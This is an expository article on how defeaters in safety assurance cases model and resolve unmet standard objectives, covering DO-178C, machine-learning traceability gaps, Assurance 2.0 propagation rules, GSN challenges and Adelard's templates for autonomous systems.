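# Defeaters in safety assurance cases: how unmet standard objectives are modelled and resolved

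## Assurance cases, standard objectives and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Developers write these cases for regulators and other reviewers, who decide whether a system such as a flight computer or a reactor protection system is fit for use. In many industries, developers must also meet objectives set by a standard, and sometimes they miss one. The system may use a technology that the standard's writers did not anticipate, or the evidence may not exist. Developers can openly record the gap in the assurance case as a defeater, which is a node in the argument that gives a reason to doubt another node.

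Definitions of an assurance case differ a little. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England, begins its definition with "a reasoned and compelling argument". In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) object to such adjectives in a similar definition, because a document may be presented as a good safety case but prove to be a poor one when evaluated. Their objection matters for defeaters because a case with an unanswered doubt is still an assurance case, though an unfinished or bad one.

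### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Safety engineers began to ask for an explicit argument in the 1970s and to break that argument into linked claims in the 1990s. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of assurance case, gives this history and builds a small example that contains all the basic parts.

In the example, software developers want to rely on test results. The top claim in the graph is that the test process is sound. Below it, an argument step leads to three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test passed) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. Each subclaim needs its own support. The oracle subclaim has another argument step below it, supported by an item of evidence, a record that engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of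 the system.

Claims are statements that can be true or false. Evidence is a description of an observation or experiment, or a pointer to one. The lower step in the graph is therefore a judgment that an observation is good enough to establish a claim, and the upper step is an inference from some claims to another.

All three subclaims in the upper step could be true and the test process still be unsound, if testing could go wrong in a fourth way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore attach a side claim to the step, asserting that the three conditions cover the only threats to the soundness of testing. The side claim makes the step deductive, so that the subclaims entail the conclusion, rather than inductive, where they only suggest it. The side claim also needs evidence, of much the same kind as a hazard analysis. Because nobody may know early in a project what the side claim should be, the manifesto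 provides a placeholder side claim that amounts to "something missing here" and stays unsupported as a reminder.

Engineers draw such graphs in two common notations. The British firm Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. In GSN a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, an argument step is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. GSN arrows run from a claim down to its support, while CAE arrows run upward. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that the notations differ more in emphasis, with CAE users explaining at length why a step holds and GSN users trying to convey the argument through the diagram's structure. A well-drawn argument may still be false in either notation, as SCSC acknowledges for GSN.

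### Objectives in DO-178C

Before assurance cases existed, standards specified what evidence developers had to produce, and in some industries they still do. The best-known of these standards is DO-178C, the guidance for civil aircraft software from the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. The first version appeared in 1982, and its committee finished the current one in November 2011.

An objective in DO-178C is something developers must achieve to show compliance. For example, one objective is that high-level requirements, which state what the software has to do, comply with the requirements for the whole system. An activity is a task that helps to meet an objective, such as a review meeting. Holloway and Graydon note that applicants may propose activities other than those in the document, so a developer who skips a suggested review can still meet the objective another way. The objectives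 are in ten annex tables, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists by process, from planning through testing to liaison with the certification authority.

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which is determined by the worst failure condition the software could cause. Rushby's summer-school lectures, *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), give the counts for Levels A to D. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that people other than the developers must do the assurance work.

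| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The totals agree with those in *Explicate ’78*, where Holloway and Graydon reconstruct DO-178C level by level as an assurance case. Their Level D argument has 26 objectives. Level B adds seven to those of Level C: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability and one on test coverage of decisions in the code. The largest increase is from D to C, where objectives first apply to low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them.

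Machine learning makes that part of the scheme hard to apply. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examine the objectives for a neural network that engineers train during development and then freeze. In ordinary software, reviewers can trace source code to the requirement it implements. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by a training algorithm, and in practice nobody can match particular weights to particular functions. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the traceability objectives are not achievable for such a model. Reviewers also cannot check the model's accuracy and consistency by reading it.

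DO-178C calls for developers to measure test coverage, which is how much of the code's structure their tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may contain functions nobody intended. The code that runs a neural network is a short sequence of arithmetic with hardly any branches, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one random input covered 100% of it. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing about what the network does. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics manufacturer, drew the same conclusion about coverage in a slide presentation. It also dismissed the traceability objectives as irrelevant to machine learning, arguing that neither weights nor lines of code represent design choices traceable to a requirement.

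Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the traceability problem at Level D by treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, and they find that a developer can satisfy every objective at that level. This approach does not help at Level C or above, where objectives for low-level requirements apply. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, which Kirov wrote for a 2026 conference, describes a dedicated standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, that was still in development at the time.

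### Defeaters

The word "defeater" comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, where it means a consideration that takes away the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the belief, though the belief may still be true.

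Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, which Rushby retells in the 2017 lectures, shows the difference between undercutting and rebutting a belief. Alice correctly believes it is two o'clock, but she read the time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Learning that the clock has stopped would undercut her belief, because she would lose her reason for it without gaining a reason to believe it is any other time. A time signal announcing three o'clock would rebut her belief.

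Both kinds of defeater occur in safety work. Suppose a case for a reactor protection system includes the claim that the system has handled a large number of consecutive demands without a failure. A log entry recording a failure during that run rebuts the claim. If the log is clean, the discovery that the engineers tested an earlier build of the software is an undercutting defeater, because the tests no longer show that the claim is true of the current build, although it may be.

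Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two kinds with a measure of the weight of evidence. Write c for a claim, ¬c for its negation and e for the evidence. The measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

If a sound test oracle would pass its validation nine times in ten and an unsound one only one time in ten, the measure is 0.8, which indicates strong evidence. It falls to zero if both would pass nine times in ten. In the manifesto's example, the requirements have changed a little since the previous version of the system, and the oracle's success against that version has no bearing on the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero and conclude that the validation record has no value without further evidence. A reviewer might still think the oracle is probably sound, but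 for other reasons. A value near zero points to an undercutting defeater, and a negative value, where the evidence fits the negation better, points to a rebutting one. For most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgments of low, medium and high rather than numbers.

Other writers added a further kind, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on a premise or an item of evidence. Rushby wrote in 2017 that the resulting taxonomy was not very helpful. He cared more that tools should let reviewers challenge any step and should keep a record of the challenge and the answer. For missed objectives, however, the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters is useful, because one gap can be both.

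The method that later work uses to resolve defeaters also comes from the manifesto. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in a physical system, and want developers to document it just as thoroughly. Their standard for a finished case is "indefeasibility", which means that the developers have attended to every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. When a reviewer raises a defeater, the developers either show by closer analysis that it is mistaken or change the system or the case so that it no longer applies.

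In Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, a defeater such as "test oracle is unsound" first appears in red, and any one red node defeats the argument above it. As developers deal with each doubt, they replace it with a positive claim, shown in blue. A side claim has to justify that the list contains all the relevant sources of doubt and no others. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency of people building a case for a system to notice what favours it. Bloomfield and Rushby supported it with worked illustrations and their own report of "some success" in training engineers, but they had not compared projects that used it with projects that did not.

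GSN gained a notation for the same purpose in 2021. A dashed arrow marks a challenge to any node or link, and a cross marks whatever the challenge has defeated. SCSC warn that authors can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it.

### What a missed objective defeats

The assurance case for a Level C neural network whose developers cannot trace its weights to requirements might contain two high-level claims. One is that the software complies with DO-178C. The other, which Holloway and Graydon put at the top of their reconstruction, is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

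An unmet objective is a rebutting defeater for the claim of compliance. According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned software level. A single clearly unmet objective therefore makes the claim false, even if the software is safe.

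The same gap normally only undercuts the claim that the network is safe. Missing traces remove a reason to believe that the developers implemented every requirement and nothing else, but they are not evidence that the network will misbehave. The network might still be safe even though the case fails to show it.

Whether a missed objective undercuts or rebuts a claim depends on why it was missed. For example, one Level D objective is that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. If the developers ran no adequate tests, they have not shown compliance, which is an undercutting defeater. If they ran the tests and the code failed, they have found a fault, which rebuts the correctness claim and may also rebut the safety claim if the requirement bears on safety. A safety claim can also face a defeater when the objective is met, as with the network that has 100% code coverage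 but whose safety claim is still open to an undercutting defeater.

Judging how much support a missed objective takes away is harder. In his 2017 lectures, Rushby said that DO-178C had a good record, with no accident or serious incident traced to a flaw in software development, but that there was no good understanding of why the guidance works or how its committees chose the objectives. Where neither DO-178C nor its companion document explained why a group of objectives was sufficient, Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting them was sufficient. In addition, some objectives concern the software itself, while others mainly justify confidence in the evidence about it. A developer who misses an objective therefore has to work out its purpose before anyone can judge how much support is lost.

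The developer then has to decide how to model the gap in the argument graph and how to treat the claims above it until it is resolved. The developer must next resolve the gap by supplying other evidence, changing the system or accepting the risk. If the repaired argument, the primary case, now supports the safety claim, the remaining question is what a secondary case can add. A secondary case is a separate argument for why the primary case deserves confidence.

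## Formal analysis: what a missing objective does to the argument

### Objectives written as claims

Developers usually bring a standard into an assurance case by writing each of its objectives as a claim. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, shows how to do this with the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Most of ISO 26262 prescribes a process, but an assurance case consists of statements that can be true or false, so each step has to be reworded. The step "hazard analysis and risk assessment" becomes the claim "safety goals are verified", and "functional safety concept" becomes "functional safety concept is verified".

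The graph also reverses the order of the steps. Engineers analyse the hazards before they write the functional safety concept, but the claim about the concept sits above the claim about the safety goals because the first depends on the second. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the "Flip-It" principle and apply it to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements. Where a step depends on several others, they apply a "Conjunctive" principle. For example, car makers estimate the severity of the harm, the probability of exposure and how controllable the event is to assign a hazard its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the development must be. The claim that the level is correct therefore has three subclaims, one for each estimate. The Conjunctive principle covers 192 of the 519 requirements in the wider set they examined.

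Chowdhury and colleagues had not yet found a requirement that they could not include in their template. Their work shows that objectives can be written as claims, but a developer may still be unable to support all of them. When a developer misses an objective, the corresponding claim has no supporting evidence.

*Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, describes an automated search for missing evidence. Engineers first model their development process, with its tasks, roles and documents, in a process editor. An algorithm compares the evidence in the model with the requirements and lists whatever is missing. Once the engineers have corrected the model, a second program turns it into an argument in which phases, activities and tasks become claims.

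Ul Muram and colleagues use the example of developing software that controls the attitude and orbit of telecommunications satellites, under the European space software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C. The standard does not list the skills each role needs, so they took these from a railway standard and from industry. Three of the five roles had enough evidence of competence. The control engineer had no certificates for a university degree or for experience with Linux, Matlab and Satsim, and the development team leader had no evidence of any skill. The program recommended that the engineers either add the certificates or explain why they had left them out.

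Ul Muram and colleagues describe the resulting arguments as free from the fallacy of omitting key evidence. However, the algorithm only matches listed evidence against listed requirements, so it can detect that a Matlab certificate is missing but not whether the certificate shows competence. It also offers little help with an objective that nobody can meet, because the developers can only explain why the evidence is absent. Someone still has to decide how that absence affects the claims higher in the argument.

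### True, false and unsupported

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give rules for calculating how a missing objective affects the argument. They wrote the rules for Clarissa/ASCE, a tool suite that extends Adelard's ASCE editor for assurance cases. Every claim has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported when the case has not shown it to be true or false. Values pass upward from the bottom of the graph.

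| Node at the bottom of the graph | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim with no subcase | Unsupported |
| Assumption, with a justification | True |
| Defeater with no subcase (a doubt) | Unsupported |
| Defeater that developers accept as a residual risk, with a justification | False |
| Reference to another case | The value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |

Evidence takes two steps. The first claim above an item of evidence describes what the engineers measured, such as "the tests achieve MC/DC coverage", a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in code. This claim is true if the evidence is present and unsupported if it is not. The next claim up draws something useful from the measurement, such as "there is no unreachable code", and its value depends on the weight of the evidence. One measure of weight that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, due to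 the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

where E is the evidence and C the useful claim. Like the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, it is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim holds. A strongly positive result makes the useful claim true, a result near zero leaves it unsupported, and a strongly negative result makes it false. Suppose a test log records many failures. If correct software would produce such a log one time in a hundred and faulty software one time in two, the ratio is 0.02 and its natural logarithm is about −3.9. The claim that the tests produced this log is true, but the claim that the software is correct is false.

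In an ordinary argument step above the evidence, the parent claim is true if the side claim and all the subclaims are true. Otherwise, the parent claim is unsupported.

This rule tests only whether the claims fit together, not whether the subclaims are a good reason to believe the parent claim. People have to judge that, by writing a justification for each step and reviewing it. Clarissa/ASCE treats every justification as good until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box that reviewers tick when they accept a step, because a defeater can record why a reviewer rejected it. However, a step nobody has reviewed has the same effect on the calculation as one that reviewers have questioned hard and accepted.

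### Why a false premise does not make the conclusion false

Readers may be surprised that a false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported instead of making it false. Each argument step is a conditional. With S for the side claim, A₁ to Aₙ for the subclaims and P for the parent claim, it has the form

S ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊃ P

or, in words, "if the side claim and all the subclaims are true, the parent claim is true". Concluding that P is false because A₁ is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, missing traces do not show that a network is unsafe, even if complete traces and good test results would together show that it is safe. In classical logic, a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its conclusion, so neither P nor its negation follows.

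Developers need a better argument if the claim "the system is safe" is unsupported, and a better system if it is false. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this difference disappears if the top claim is worded as "the argument establishes that the system is safe", because a value of unsupported then amounts to false.

A false subclaim makes the parent claim false when the parent claim is equivalent to its subclaims taken together, as it is for the claim of compliance with DO-178C. The rule for ordinary steps would still mark the parent claim as unsupported, because the tool does not interpret the wording of claims and so cannot detect the equivalence. Bloomfield and colleagues advise authors to use a special kind of defeater in such cases.

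### Ordinary and exact defeaters

An ordinary defeater, which Bloomfield and colleagues also call exploratory, can point at any node. It affects that node if the node is a claim or another defeater, and the claim directly above if the node is an argument step or an item of evidence. If the defeater is false, the rest of the case is evaluated as if the defeater were absent. If the defeater is true or unsupported, the affected claim becomes unsupported, whatever support it already has.

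A bare doubt therefore blocks a claim as effectively as a proven objection. Developers have to look at the defeater's own value to decide what to do about a blocked claim. If the defeater is unsupported, they need to investigate further. If it is true, they must change the case, and perhaps the system, or accept the risk. Even a true defeater does not make the claim false, because it may call the claim into question without contradicting it.

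The calculation also relies on people to attach only relevant defeaters. If a reviewer attached "the test report contains a spelling mistake" to a safety claim, the claim would become unsupported just as it would after a serious objection.

An exact defeater is the negation of its target, which can be a claim or another defeater, and it replaces any argument beneath that node. A true exact defeater makes its target false, a false one makes it true, and an unsupported one leaves it unsupported. Authors must mark exact defeaters themselves because the tool cannot reliably detect negation in ordinary English.

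An exact defeater solves the problem with the compliance claim by making that claim false. It would read "the software does not comply with DO-178C" and would be supported by the fact that the developers have not met one of the applicable objectives. The same gap, entered as an ordinary defeater against the safety claim, would make that claim unsupported. These are the results expected of a rebutting and an undercutting defeater, respectively.

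Exact defeaters also allow eliminative argumentation, a style of assurance case that Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed from an idea of Francis Bacon's. Its users try to refute "the system is unsafe" instead of supporting "the system is safe".

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate both kinds of defeater with the case for a newly installed electric light. The positive argument is that the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK, with a side claim that nothing else matters. An ordinary defeater to the side claim is that the bulb, switch or wiring might work now but soon fail. Any one of these possibilities would sustain the defeater, so its argument step joins them with "or" instead of the usual "and".

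Bloomfield and colleagues then attack one possibility with an exact defeater, "bulb has long life". The bulb is an LED, so the exact defeater is true, and the claim that the bulb will wear out is false. But nobody has developed the claims about the switch and the wiring, so they and the ordinary defeater remain unsupported. The ordinary defeater still blocks the side claim and the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that future failure is a valid concern and that the positive argument should cover it.

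Refuting the other two possibilities would not be enough to remove the doubt about the light. Under the published rule for an "or" step, the parent claim is true if the side claim and at least one subclaim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported, never false. Even if the electrician showed that the bulb, the switch and the wiring will all last, the ordinary defeater would therefore still be unsupported rather than false. The same difficulty affects eliminative arguments, which try to establish safety by refuting every reason for danger. That inference is valid only if the list of reasons is complete, and the rules do not provide for it. One solution is to direct an exact defeater at the ordinary defeater and support it with a positive argument that covers all three parts.

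### An illustration: the classifier that nobody can trace

In an invented example, the top claim of an assurance case is that an image classifier is acceptably safe for its intended use. An argument step below it has two subclaims: the classifier meets its accuracy requirement on the test images, and the test images represent the conditions of use. A side claim is that these two conditions are enough for acceptable safety. The test results are good, reviewers have accepted the support for both subclaims and the side claim, and the top claim is true.

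The applicable standard also has a traceability objective, which the developers cannot meet for the trained network.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why good test results alone cannot show that a system meets a very demanding safety target. If a system runs for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft regulators can certify systems to that level only because they have other information about them, and traceability is one possible source of it.

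Suppose first that the developers add the objective as an ordinary claim, "traceability is shown", beside the two existing subclaims. The new claim has no subcase, so it is unsupported. Because it is also a premise of the step to the top claim, the top claim becomes unsupported too. The developers therefore do not need a defeater to block the top claim.

Now suppose that they enter "traceability is missing" as a supporting claim. Their report on failed attempts to trace the network is excellent evidence that this claim is true. Since every other premise is also true, the calculation makes the top claim true, and so counts a proven gap in the system's favour. If a researcher later found a way to trace the network, "traceability is missing" would become false and the top claim would become unsupported, so better evidence about the system would weaken the case. The automatic check does not catch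 the mistake because the argument has the right form. A person has to read the step and see that missing traceability is no reason to think a classifier is safe.

Finally, suppose the developers enter the same words, "traceability is missing", as an ordinary defeater pointing at the side claim. The side claim becomes unsupported, even though reviewers had accepted its support, and the top claim does too as a result. The two subclaims about testing are still true.

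The table shows the value of the top claim under each treatment.

| How the developers enter the gap | Before anyone investigates | After they prove the gap | If they close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Supporting claim, "traceability is shown" | Unsupported | Unsupported | True |
| (b) Supporting claim, "traceability is missing" | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| (c) Defeater, "traceability is missing" | Unsupported | Unsupported | True |

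Treatments (a) and (c) give the same result in every column, so the reason for using a defeater has to be something other than the value of the top claim.

One advantage of the defeater is that it leaves the remedy open. Treatment (a) makes traceability a premise, so the developers can complete the argument as drawn only by tracing the network, which they cannot do. The defeater in (c) challenges the claim that the tests are enough, and the developers may be able to answer it with other evidence.

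A reviewer can also attach a defeater to an assumption, which cannot take a supporting claim. Suppose the developers had assumed that the test images represent the conditions of use. An assumption counts as true and has no argument step beneath it, so no one could add a premise there. A reviewer who doubted the assumption could attach a defeater directly to it, which would make it unsupported without anyone redrawing the argument.

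A defeater's target shows developers where to look for the problem, even when a different target would give the top claim the same value. Pointing the traceability defeater at the accuracy claim, for example, would also block the top claim, but developers would then recheck test results that have nothing wrong with them instead of asking whether those results are enough.

The defeater's other advantage is that it records why a claim is unsupported. An undeveloped claim looks the same whether the developers have not started work on it or have found the work impossible. The standard format in which Ul Muram and colleagues generate their arguments has a flag for claims that need further development, but the flag doesn't explain why. A defeater states the objection and can have its own subcase, such as the report on the failed attempts. After resolving the problem, the developers can keep the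 defeater as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how they dealt with it.

The wording of a defeater affects whether developers can refute it. They cannot refute "traceability is missing" while the network remains untraceable. They could change the case and then mark the defeater as addressed, after which the tool treats it as a comment. Alternatively, they could state the concern behind the objective, such as "without traceability, the tests may miss behaviour that no requirement calls for". Other evidence might refute that defeater even if the network still can't be traced.

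The developers might also accept the gap as a residual risk. The rules would then set the defeater to false, making the top claim true again. The calculation gives an accepted risk and a refuted doubt the same value, so a regulator who looked only at the top claim could not tell them apart.

### Running the rules as a program

Bloomfield and colleagues also translate their rules into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver works out what follows from a list of facts and rules. An ordinary argument step becomes

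`parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The parent claim follows if the subclaims and side claims are true and the defeater is false. If no defeater points at the claim or its argument step, the last term is absent.

The minus sign is strict negation, which requires a proof that the defeater is false. Answer set programming also has a weaker negation, `NOT`, which requires only that there is no proof that the defeater is true. If the rule used `NOT`, a doubt that nobody had investigated would have no effect, because nobody would have proved it. With strict negation, the solver in the classifier case cannot derive the side claim until the developers have shown that the defeater is false.

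*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a plug-in that exports an assurance case from ASCE to a solver called s(CASP). Whoever writes the case first divides each claim into an object, a property and an environment. In the paper's case study of ArduCopter, open-source control software for drones, the object "ArduCopter software" has the property "fit for purpose" in its "intended environment". The solver tries to prove the top claim. If it cannot, a query for the negation of the claim returns the unresolved defeaters.

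The solver can also find gaps that nobody has entered as defeaters, provided someone has written a rule about what a complete case contains. One ArduCopter rule covers the claim that requirements testing conforms to DO-178C. It requires evidence that test cases cover the requirements, that the tests passed and that they achieved structural coverage of the code. Another rule requires the developers to have completed every assessment, and the solver found no evidence in the case that they had completed the security assessment.

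A similar rule could require a traceability property for the image classifier. The solver would then report that the property was absent, but it could not determine whether the absence made the classifier less safe. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in avionics and the nuclear industry, but they do not say how many faults the analysis found or how much review time it saved.

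When the rules appeared, the main tool, Clarissa/ASCE, did not yet support reasoning with false claims, as Bloomfield and colleagues noted in May 2024. This does not affect the classifier case while the gap is open, because that calculation needs only the values true and unsupported. When developers try to refute a defeater, however, the tool cannot calculate that an argument has refuted it, so someone has to record the result by hand.

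It is unclear whether the tool can do this now. Bloomfield and Rushby's project page, updated since the 2024 report, lists Clarissa's tools for logical and probabilistic assessment, defeaters and residual doubts, but does not mention reasoning with false claims. Adelard advertises automatic checks of an argument's structure in the commercial version of ASCE, but does not mention such reasoning either. Version 5.1, released in October 2022, lets users add defeaters, write responses to them, mark them as addressed and hide them. Adelard's release notes, *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, do not describe any calculation of how a defeater affects the claims above it.

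### Expert judgement in GSN

The dialectic extension of GSN has much the same purpose, but a challenge comes from an ordinary goal or solution instead of a special kind of node. Only the dashed arrow shows that the goal or solution opposes its target. The mistake in treatment (b) is therefore to draw the wrong arrow. A goal that reads "traceability is missing" counts in the classifier's favour if the author connects it with a normal support arrow instead of a dashed one.

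SCSC treat the inference from several supporting goals to the goal above them as indivisible, so an author cannot challenge just one of the arrows. In the classifier case, a reviewer who thought the two testing goals were insufficient would have to challenge the strategy node between them and the top goal, first inserting one if the graph had none.

The effect of an uninvestigated doubt depends on the process a project adopts. In the worked example from SCSC, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target recovers if a further challenge defeats the first. SCSC also allows for a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt for someone to resolve later. Under the 2024 rules, every open doubt blocks the claim it affects, so projects do not have this choice.

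The larger difference is in how a defeat affects claims further up the graph. SCSC treats whether to propagate it as "a matter for expert judgement" and expects that authors will more often redraw the argument at that point instead. In one of its examples, a challenge defeats the strategy that connects a goal to its two supporting goals. The experts judge that the goal is still true but now has no support, and the developers must fix this before they finish the case. Bloomfield and colleagues write that GSN lacks the value "unsupported". GSN has no symbol or rule for it, but the experts in this example plainly use the idea.

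In another of the SCSC examples, three goals support a fourth. The three might be based on the product, the development process and experience in the field. Counter-evidence defeats one of them, and the experts decide that the other two still support the fourth goal, though less strongly. Under the 2024 rules, losing any one subclaim would leave the parent claim unsupported. Developers who thought that two lines of argument were enough would have to redraw the step with two subclaims and justify it again.

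Bloomfield and colleagues are strict because, if alternative arguments for a claim were joined by "or", developers could complete one and neglect the others, which would defeat the purpose of having several. But their three values cannot express the experts' conclusion that a claim still has support, only less of it. *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence, can express this because its defeaters lower confidence in a claim by degrees. GSN leaves the matter to the experts, and two of them could disagree about whether the top goal survives the same challenge to the classifier. SCSC recommend that they write down their reasons in the text that accompanies the graph.

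## Worked templates: turning a defeater into a supported claim

The propagation rules determine how an open defeater affects a case, but not what developers should replace it with. Three years before the rules appeared, Adelard published worked examples of replacing a defeater in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote the templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the UK Ministry of Defence.

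### Adelard's templates and workshops

The five templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor that checks a machine learning component, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system after deployment. Adelard had in mind a vehicle that carries equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone, and it excluded systems that can fight autonomously. It intended the templates as a starting point rather than forms to fill in, so each diagram comes with a long discussion of what could go wrong.

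Adelard held two workshops in 2020 to look for defeaters, one in June on requirements and one in July on the sensor and its monitor. People from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl, along with experts on autonomous systems from the United States and Germany, brainstormed reasons why the arguments might fail. Adelard used the results to draw up tables of defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues report that every requirements defeater already had a place in the overall case, and they take some assurance from this. The finding is weak evidence that the templates are complete, because Adelard had presented parts of them at the workshops.

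The requirements template argues that the safety requirements capture everything safety depends on, because they are well-defined, complete and valid. Its table lists 18 defeaters, with the claims each one threatens and some possible mitigations. Five of them are:

| Defeater | Claims it threatens | Possible mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are hard to trace in machine learning components | Well-defined | More testing to compensate, including tests after each change |
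| Requirements are hard to allocate between machine learning and traditional components | Well-defined | A monitor, with conservative estimates of performance |
| Test cases are hard to derive from requirements when testing uses simulation | Well-defined, valid | Review of test cases, extra test cases, testing at many levels |
| Developers cannot identify established standards | Complete | Broad expertise, available good practice with reasons for any deviation, thorough risk analysis, limited deployment |
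| Developers cannot find practicable design controls for machine learning | Valid | Monitors, more operator controls, limited deployment, or not deploying at all |

The defeater about standards concerns a lack of established standards, which is a more basic problem than a missed objective. In UK defence work, developers commonly tailor a standard to their system and then fill in a compliance matrix, which shows where they comply and justifies any departures. This works only if a standard covers most of the relevant issues. Bloomfield and colleagues found few standards for autonomous systems in 2021, and those were largely unproven. Developers could comply with all of them and still doubt that they had covered good practice. The suggested mitigations would not produce an established standard, so at best they would support a different claim, that the requirements are complete enough without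 one.

Adelard had no ready solution for some defeaters. For example, performance measures for machine learning are hard to compare and combine, and the only mitigation listed in the sensor table is "further research". A developer who meets that defeater today may be unable to turn it into a supported claim.

### From red nodes to supported claims

Bloomfield and colleagues use the claim that the requirements are well-defined to show how to convert defeaters into supported claims. They first draw the defeaters about traceability, allocation and test cases as red ovals in a branch for doubts beside the main argument. Anyone writing a real case would have to justify this list of defeaters. In the example, the justification is that suitably qualified and experienced people identified them in a review. A sceptic could also doubt the reviewers, and then the evidence supporting them, so Adelard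 advises against adding layers out of proportion to the problem.

The next step is to turn the red nodes into normal claims "by supporting them with adequate evidence". In the worked examples, the developers find evidence for an answer to the defeater, and that answer becomes the new claim. Following the quoted wording literally would be a mistake, because evidence for "traceability is unclear" would prove the defeater.

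Developers can often trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters or test cases, but not to the parts of a network that implement it. They can therefore show that the network handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement in every case. Adelard suggests running more tests and simulations, each traced to the requirement. Developers can also rewrite the requirement to state more exactly what the system can and cannot detect. This may limit how people can use the system, but it leaves a claim that the evidence can support.

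Allocating requirements is difficult because a machine learning component may perform well on one part of a requirement and badly on another. Developers can add monitors to manage the weak part, change the requirement to one the component can meet, or assign a demanding requirement to several sensors together. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a precision of 0.9 (the share of detections that are correct) and a recall of 0.9 (the share of real objects detected), a majority vote raises both to 0.991.

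These safeguards introduce new doubts. The five sensors might all miss a kind of object that was absent from their training data, and then the figure of 0.991 would not hold. Adelard's table for the monitor template includes the defeaters that the monitor's checks may not be independent enough of the sensor and that oversensitive checks may make the wider system unsafe. Developers who answer the allocation defeater with a monitor therefore have to answer these two as well.

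Test cases are hard to derive when a requirement is broad or ambiguous. Adelard again suggests more testing and better requirements, which help each other. An engineer who cannot state a test's expected result has found a fault in the requirement and can correct it before writing the next test.

### Why a new label is not enough

Bloomfield and colleagues let an active defeater override all other evidence because they wanted to identify the contested parts of a case, not to judge which side is stronger. A thousand more successful tests of the image classifier would therefore not resolve the traceability defeater by themselves. Someone has to argue that the tests answer the doubt, and converting the defeater into a supported claim adds that argument to the graph.

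Replacing a defeater with a claim does not improve the case unless evidence supports the new claim. Suppose the developers replace the red node "traceability is missing" with a blue one, "other evidence makes up for the missing traces". If the new claim has no subcase, the claims above it remain unsupported, just as they were under the defeater. The developers could get around this by choosing a claim that is easy to prove, such as "the team has reviewed traceability". The top claim would then evaluate to true, but the case would be no better, and only a reviewer who read that step could notice.

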